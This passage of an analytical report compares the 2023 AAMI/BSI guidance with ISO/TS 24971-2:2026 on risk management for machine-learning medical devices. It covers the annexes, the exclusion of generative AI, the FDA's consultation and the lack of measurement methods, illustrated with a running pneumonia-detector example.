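The suggested controls mostly concern versions and monitoring. SFDA wants the plan to define what triggers an update, manage the risks of the update process, and allow a return to an earlier version if necessary. Rowley and colleagues report that participants in the 2018 workshops proposed declaring and locking each new version of a learning system. AAMI and BSI recommend comparing real-time performance with the developer's predictions. For the pneumonia detector, this comparison would work only if the hospital had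 an independent way of finding missed cases, such as later scans or readmissions.

Few patients had been exposed to this hazard when AAMI wrote the report. AAMI and BSI noted in 2020, citing an FDA discussion paper, that every approved AI device was locked while providing care. In 2024, Hill still described continuously learning algorithms as at a much earlier stage than locked ones.

### The annexes

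Annex B of the 2023 text has three tables of examples. The first covers hazards, the second covers events and circumstances, and the third follows the chain from hazard to harm and adds possible controls. According to the BSI preview, they correspond to Tables C.1, C.2 and C.3 of ISO 14971, so a manufacturer can extend a hazard list it already has. Each table is about a page long, so the examples can hardly be exhaustive.

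Annex C is a single page on personnel qualifications, included because the task force found that a lack of practical knowledge was behind many failures. Baird told TechNation that developers need to understand the context of use and draw on the experience of the people around them. SFDA adds that data scientists should join the team that manages risk. In the pneumonia example, a data scientist might notice that the training set contains no women, and a nurse would know that staff will use the detector on women anyway.

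Annex D, on autonomous systems, starts from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's categories for medical software, which Hill reproduces. Category IV software has the greatest potential impact on patients.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
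| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

If pneumonia counts as a serious condition, a detector that makes the diagnosis is in category III, and one that only moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue is in category II. These categories depend on how much the software's information matters to a healthcare decision, so they fit less well when the device decides and acts by itself than when a person makes the decision. The annex therefore offers what its contents page calls a "possible adaptation" of the categories, but the adapted table is in the paid text. RegDesk's summary of the Saudi guidance gives one control for such systems, a hand-off strategy that lets the user take over.

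## What did ISO change in 2026, and where does the guidance stop short?

Like the AAMI/BSI guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2 follows ISO 14971 clause by clause. It has longer lists of hazards and questions, and more advice on what to do once a device is in use. But it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, and it rarely explains how to measure the hazards it names.

### The route to ISO

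In June 2023, AAMI and BSI were planning to propose TIR34971 as an international standard to ISO/TC 210, the ISO committee for medical device quality management, and to its counterpart at the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO registered a committee draft on 5 January 2024. That May, CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved a parallel project whose scope still matched the AAMI/BSI scope almost word for word.

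The committee then rewrote the text. Members voted on a first final draft, ISO (2025), from 28 August to 20 November 2025. The next day, the catalogue listed the draft as under publication, but ISO held another vote on a revised final draft from 26 February to 21 May 2026. ISO published the specification, ISO (2026), on 17 June.

In the introduction, ISO acknowledges that TIR34971 "provided valuable input for this document". The sentence appears in the February 2026 draft and, according to an extract in Certifico's *ISO/TS 24971-2:2026* (2026), in the published version. "Input" is a fair description, because ISO reorganised the material instead of adopting it whole. ISO also published the document as a technical specification, whereas AAMI and BSI had planned to propose an international standard.

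### Differences from the 2023 text

A free sample from CEN (2026) contains most of the main clauses of the February 2026 draft. The best free source on the annexes is NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review of the published specification. NSF is a testing and certification organisation that sells regulatory services to device makers.

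| Subject | Joint text (2023) | ISO/TS 24971-2 (2026) | Basis for the 2026 column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of clauses | Follows ISO 14971 | The same | February draft |
| New requirements | None, according to the introduction | None, according to the introduction | February draft |
| Bias | No separate annex | Annex A, three pages | February draft |
| Examples of hazards | Three tables, about a page each | Annex B, five pages, with a 15-row table | February draft; NSF for the rows |
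| Questions about safety characteristics | About six pages in clause 5 | Annex C, nine pages | February draft |
| Team competences | One-page annex on qualifications, plus a short clause | Seven competences in clause 4.3 | February draft |
| Autonomy | Adapts the regulators' software categories | Six-level scale | NSF |
| Generative AI | No exclusion in the scope | Excluded | February draft and ISO's catalogue |

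The annexes grew from about 7 pages to 19, while the main clauses became slightly shorter. Much of the growth came from moving the questions about a device's characteristics from clause 5 to Annex C. NSF considers the hazard table the most useful part and says it is substantially larger than its predecessor. The table covers familiar topics such as data quality, bias and overtrust, and links each hazard to the resulting harm and possible controls. NSF also warns manufacturers not to treat the questions in Annex C as a checklist.

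The list of risks no longer includes health inequity, which AAMI and BSI had added to the scope in 2023. The 2023 introduction's warning that AI could increase inequalities is also gone. One possible reason is that ISO 14971's definition of harm covers a missed pneumonia but not inequity in itself. The new annex on bias may cover some of the same ground.

The team that manages risk should now include people who understand:

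- machine-learning practice
- the computer systems on which the device will run
- simulation and algorithm testing
- software validation
- usability
- the clinical workflow
- data management

This extends the AAMI task force's finding that developers often knew their data but not how people would use the product. One person could presumably cover several of these areas, which matters for a small company.

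The autonomy scale runs from level 0 (manual support) to level 5 (full autonomy with continuous learning). A fully autonomous device with a locked model would presumably rank lower, although it could do just as much harm.

### Changes after release

NSF finds the guidance on planning and post-production activities the most demanding in practice. The guidance distinguishes three ways of changing a device after release, which the pneumonia detector from the previous section can illustrate. The descriptions of these changes follow the February draft's account of how a manufacturer develops and trains a model.

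| Change | What the manufacturer does | Pneumonia detector |
|---|---|---|
| Concept improvement | Revisits the design, such as the type of model | Redesigns the detector to use two X-ray views instead of one |
| Retraining | Keeps the design and learns new parameters from collected data | Adds X-rays of women and trains the model again |
| Continuous learning | Lets the model update with each new patient | Updates the detector after every radiologist's report |

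The manufacturer can test a redesigned or retrained detector before release, but has to limit what a continuously learning detector can learn and monitor it in use.

If managing risk requires retraining, the draft says the plan should define what triggers it, how often the manufacturer checks for those triggers and what the process involves. The plan may also provide for a return to an earlier version. The manufacturer can simulate that return beforehand, and should check that it doesn't bring back old risks or create new ones. For instance, an earlier version of the detector might again miss more cases in women.

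One sentence in this part of the draft uses "shall". If the manufacturer considers performance monitoring necessary for safety, the plan "shall include" the methods and the data to collect. This wording is stronger than expected in guidance that adds no requirements, but it may change little in practice because ISO 14971 already requires the plan to cover the collection and review of post-production information.

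### The exclusion of generative AI

The specification does not apply to devices "employing large language models (LLM) or generative AI" (Clause 1). A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to process and produce language. Generative AI is the broader category of systems that produce new content, including images and sound.

ISO probably added the exclusion between the two votes. Neither the scope summary in ISO's July 2025 project entry nor the summary of the August draft mentions it. This evidence is not conclusive, because CEN's catalogue still shows the old summary with the February draft, even though clause 1 of that draft contains the exclusion.

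The February draft's introduction gives no reason, nor do ISO's catalogue page and the page for BSI's UK edition, *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*. The introduction even lists generative AI among the technologies in use today.

NSF objects that the exclusion contradicts the document's own definitions. The February draft defines a machine-learning model as one that is trained with an algorithm and generates predictions from input data. Large language models fit that definition, and draft terminology from ISO/IEC (2025) also classes them as machine-learning models.

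A document can cover a category and leave out some of its members without contradiction, but nobody can tell exactly where the draft's boundary lies. The draft defines twelve terms, but not "large language model" or "generative AI". NSF points to hybrid devices, such as an image denoiser built with a generative model, or a language model that can only choose from a fixed set of answers.

Suppose the maker of the pneumonia detector adds a generative model that cleans up grainy X-rays before the detector reads them. The device now uses generative AI, so on a literal reading the specification no longer applies to any part of it. The detector hasn't changed, so its training data may still lack women and doctors may still trust it too much. The generative model also adds a hazard, because it could smooth away the faint shadow that shows pneumonia.

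Suppose instead that the maker replaces the detector with a language model that can read images but may answer only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The literal reading excludes this device too, even though the maker can measure its sensitivity in men and women as before.

Excluded devices still have to meet ISO 14971 wherever it applies. A sensible manufacturer would use the relevant parts of the specification anyway, analyse the generative component separately and, as NSF advises, justify the boundary in the risk file. The 2023 text has no such exclusion, so it nominally covers more devices than its successor, but that doesn't make it adequate for them. For example, none of the hazards Hill lists from it involves a model making up a finding.

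### The case for the exclusion

The best argument for the exclusion is that the guidance relies on tests that do not work well for open-ended output. A manufacturer can check a model's output of "pneumonia" against a confirmed diagnosis. A written summary of a patient's history has many acceptable versions and many ways to be wrong, and the same input can produce different summaries. According to NSF, the specification assumes models with a limited range of outputs, a known right answer and testable acceptance criteria. NSF adds that most machine-learning devices now on the market fit this description.

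Device makers may also lack control over the model they use. Many generative products build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often comes from another company. The draft's preferred controls include checking the training data and choosing the learning algorithm, and a device maker that licenses a foundation model may be able to do neither. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a law firm's summary of the FDA's plans, notes that manufacturers may have to monitor the foundation model as well as their own.

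The terminology was also unfinished. The ISO/IEC amendment on generative AI was still a draft in November 2025, and ISO/IEC planned to publish it in March 2027. Waiting for it would have delayed guidance that makers of ordinary classifiers could use immediately.

These arguments justify excluding devices that write free text, but they are much weaker for a language model that gives one of two answers. Excluding devices by their type of output, instead of the technology inside them, would have fitted the arguments better.

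### The FDA's consultation

The FDA is working on the same problem. On 18 August 2026, it issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), in which it said these devices may have risks that other AI devices do not. The agency stressed that the paper was neither draft guidance nor a proposed change in policy. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

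Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes its 26 questions and its main proposal to rate risk on two scales. One covers what the device does, from giving non-directive information to acting with full autonomy. The other covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Lenz compares the scales to probability and severity in ISO 14971, but the comparison is only approximate because autonomy affects how likely someone is to catch an error, not how often the device makes one.

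The paper also proposes testing such devices somewhat as doctors are tested, first with standard benchmarks and then by confirming performance in clinical conditions. Lenz notes that the FDA is still asking for advice on sample sizes, and that the paper does not discuss how manufacturers should derive acceptance criteria for devices whose output varies. ISO's committee would have faced the same questions if it had kept generative AI in scope.

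The comment period closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them. On 3 November, Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the agency planned to develop policy. Until it does, makers of these devices have neither ISO's machine-learning guidance nor a settled FDA approach to follow.

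### Naming hazards without measuring them

NSF's other objection, which applies to every device in scope, is that the specification identifies concerns but rarely gives guidance on how much they matter or how to measure them. NSF's examples are the number of patients needed in a test, the reliability of labels, the risks of selecting features, and how much a model's performance may drift before someone must act. NSF has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since manufacturers who find the guidance incomplete may pay for help, but the February draft supports it because it adds nothing specific to machine learning on risk evaluation.

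The pneumonia detector shows how much this leaves open. Its manufacturer requires a sensitivity of at least 85% for women. Suppose a new version detects 90% of the women with pneumonia in a test. Whether that is good enough depends on how many such women were tested. The table uses the Wilson interval, a standard statistical method, to give the range of true sensitivities that fit each result.

| Women with pneumonia tested | Cases found | Measured sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
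|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 90% | 77% to 96% |
| 400 | 360 | 90% | 87% to 93% |

The smaller test leaves a real possibility that the detector fails the limit, while the larger one makes this unlikely. If 10% of the women scanned have pneumonia, the manufacturer would need to scan about 4,000 women to find 400 cases. A manufacturer could read the advice to use representative test data, run the smaller test and believe it had done enough.

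The draft describes one concrete test, for demographic bias in a diagnostic system. The manufacturer submits a patient record, notes the diagnosis, changes a detail such as age or gender, and compares the new diagnosis with the old. The draft notes that some conditions do depend on such details. The test can also miss bias. If the pneumonia detector reads only the image, changing "female" to "male" in the record changes nothing, so the detector passes even if it misses more cases in women. The draft also doesn't specify how many records to test or how large a difference matters.

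It also provides for estimating a risk from severity alone when the manufacturer cannot estimate the probability. This is cautious, but it hides differences between devices. Because untreated pneumonia can kill, a detector that misses 5% of cases would get the same severity-only estimate as one that misses 20%.

NSF concedes that leaving out the numbers is arguably appropriate for a technical specification. That is right for acceptable levels of risk, since no single threshold could suit both a pneumonia detector and an insulin pump. It is less convincing for methods, because a worked example of choosing a sample size would help many manufacturers without telling them what risk to accept.

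NSF's praise for the hazard table is also expert opinion, not a measurement. Researchers could test whether the guidance helps by having two groups of experienced teams assess the same device, giving the guidance to only one group, and comparing the hazards each group finds with those that later appear in use.

### Status of the 2023 documents

The ISO specification does not automatically replace TIR34971 or BS/AAMI 34971, because AAMI and BSI decide whether to withdraw them. The American National Standards Institute's online store lists AAMI's TIR34971 as "Most recent" and shows no replacement, but the listing is undated and may be older than the ISO specification. BSI's page for the UK edition of the specification does not mention withdrawing BS/AAMI 34971. FDA recognition is separate, and manufacturers still have to check the agency's database for it.

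ISO is also working on a successor to its general guidance, ISO/TR 24971. The work began on 6 July 2026, according to *ISO/AWI TS 24971-1*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards institute. The successor will become Part 1 of the series that includes the machine-learning specification. The February draft of Part 2 cites specific clauses and annexes of the 2020 edition of ISO/TR 24971, so ISO may have to update those references when Part 1 appears.
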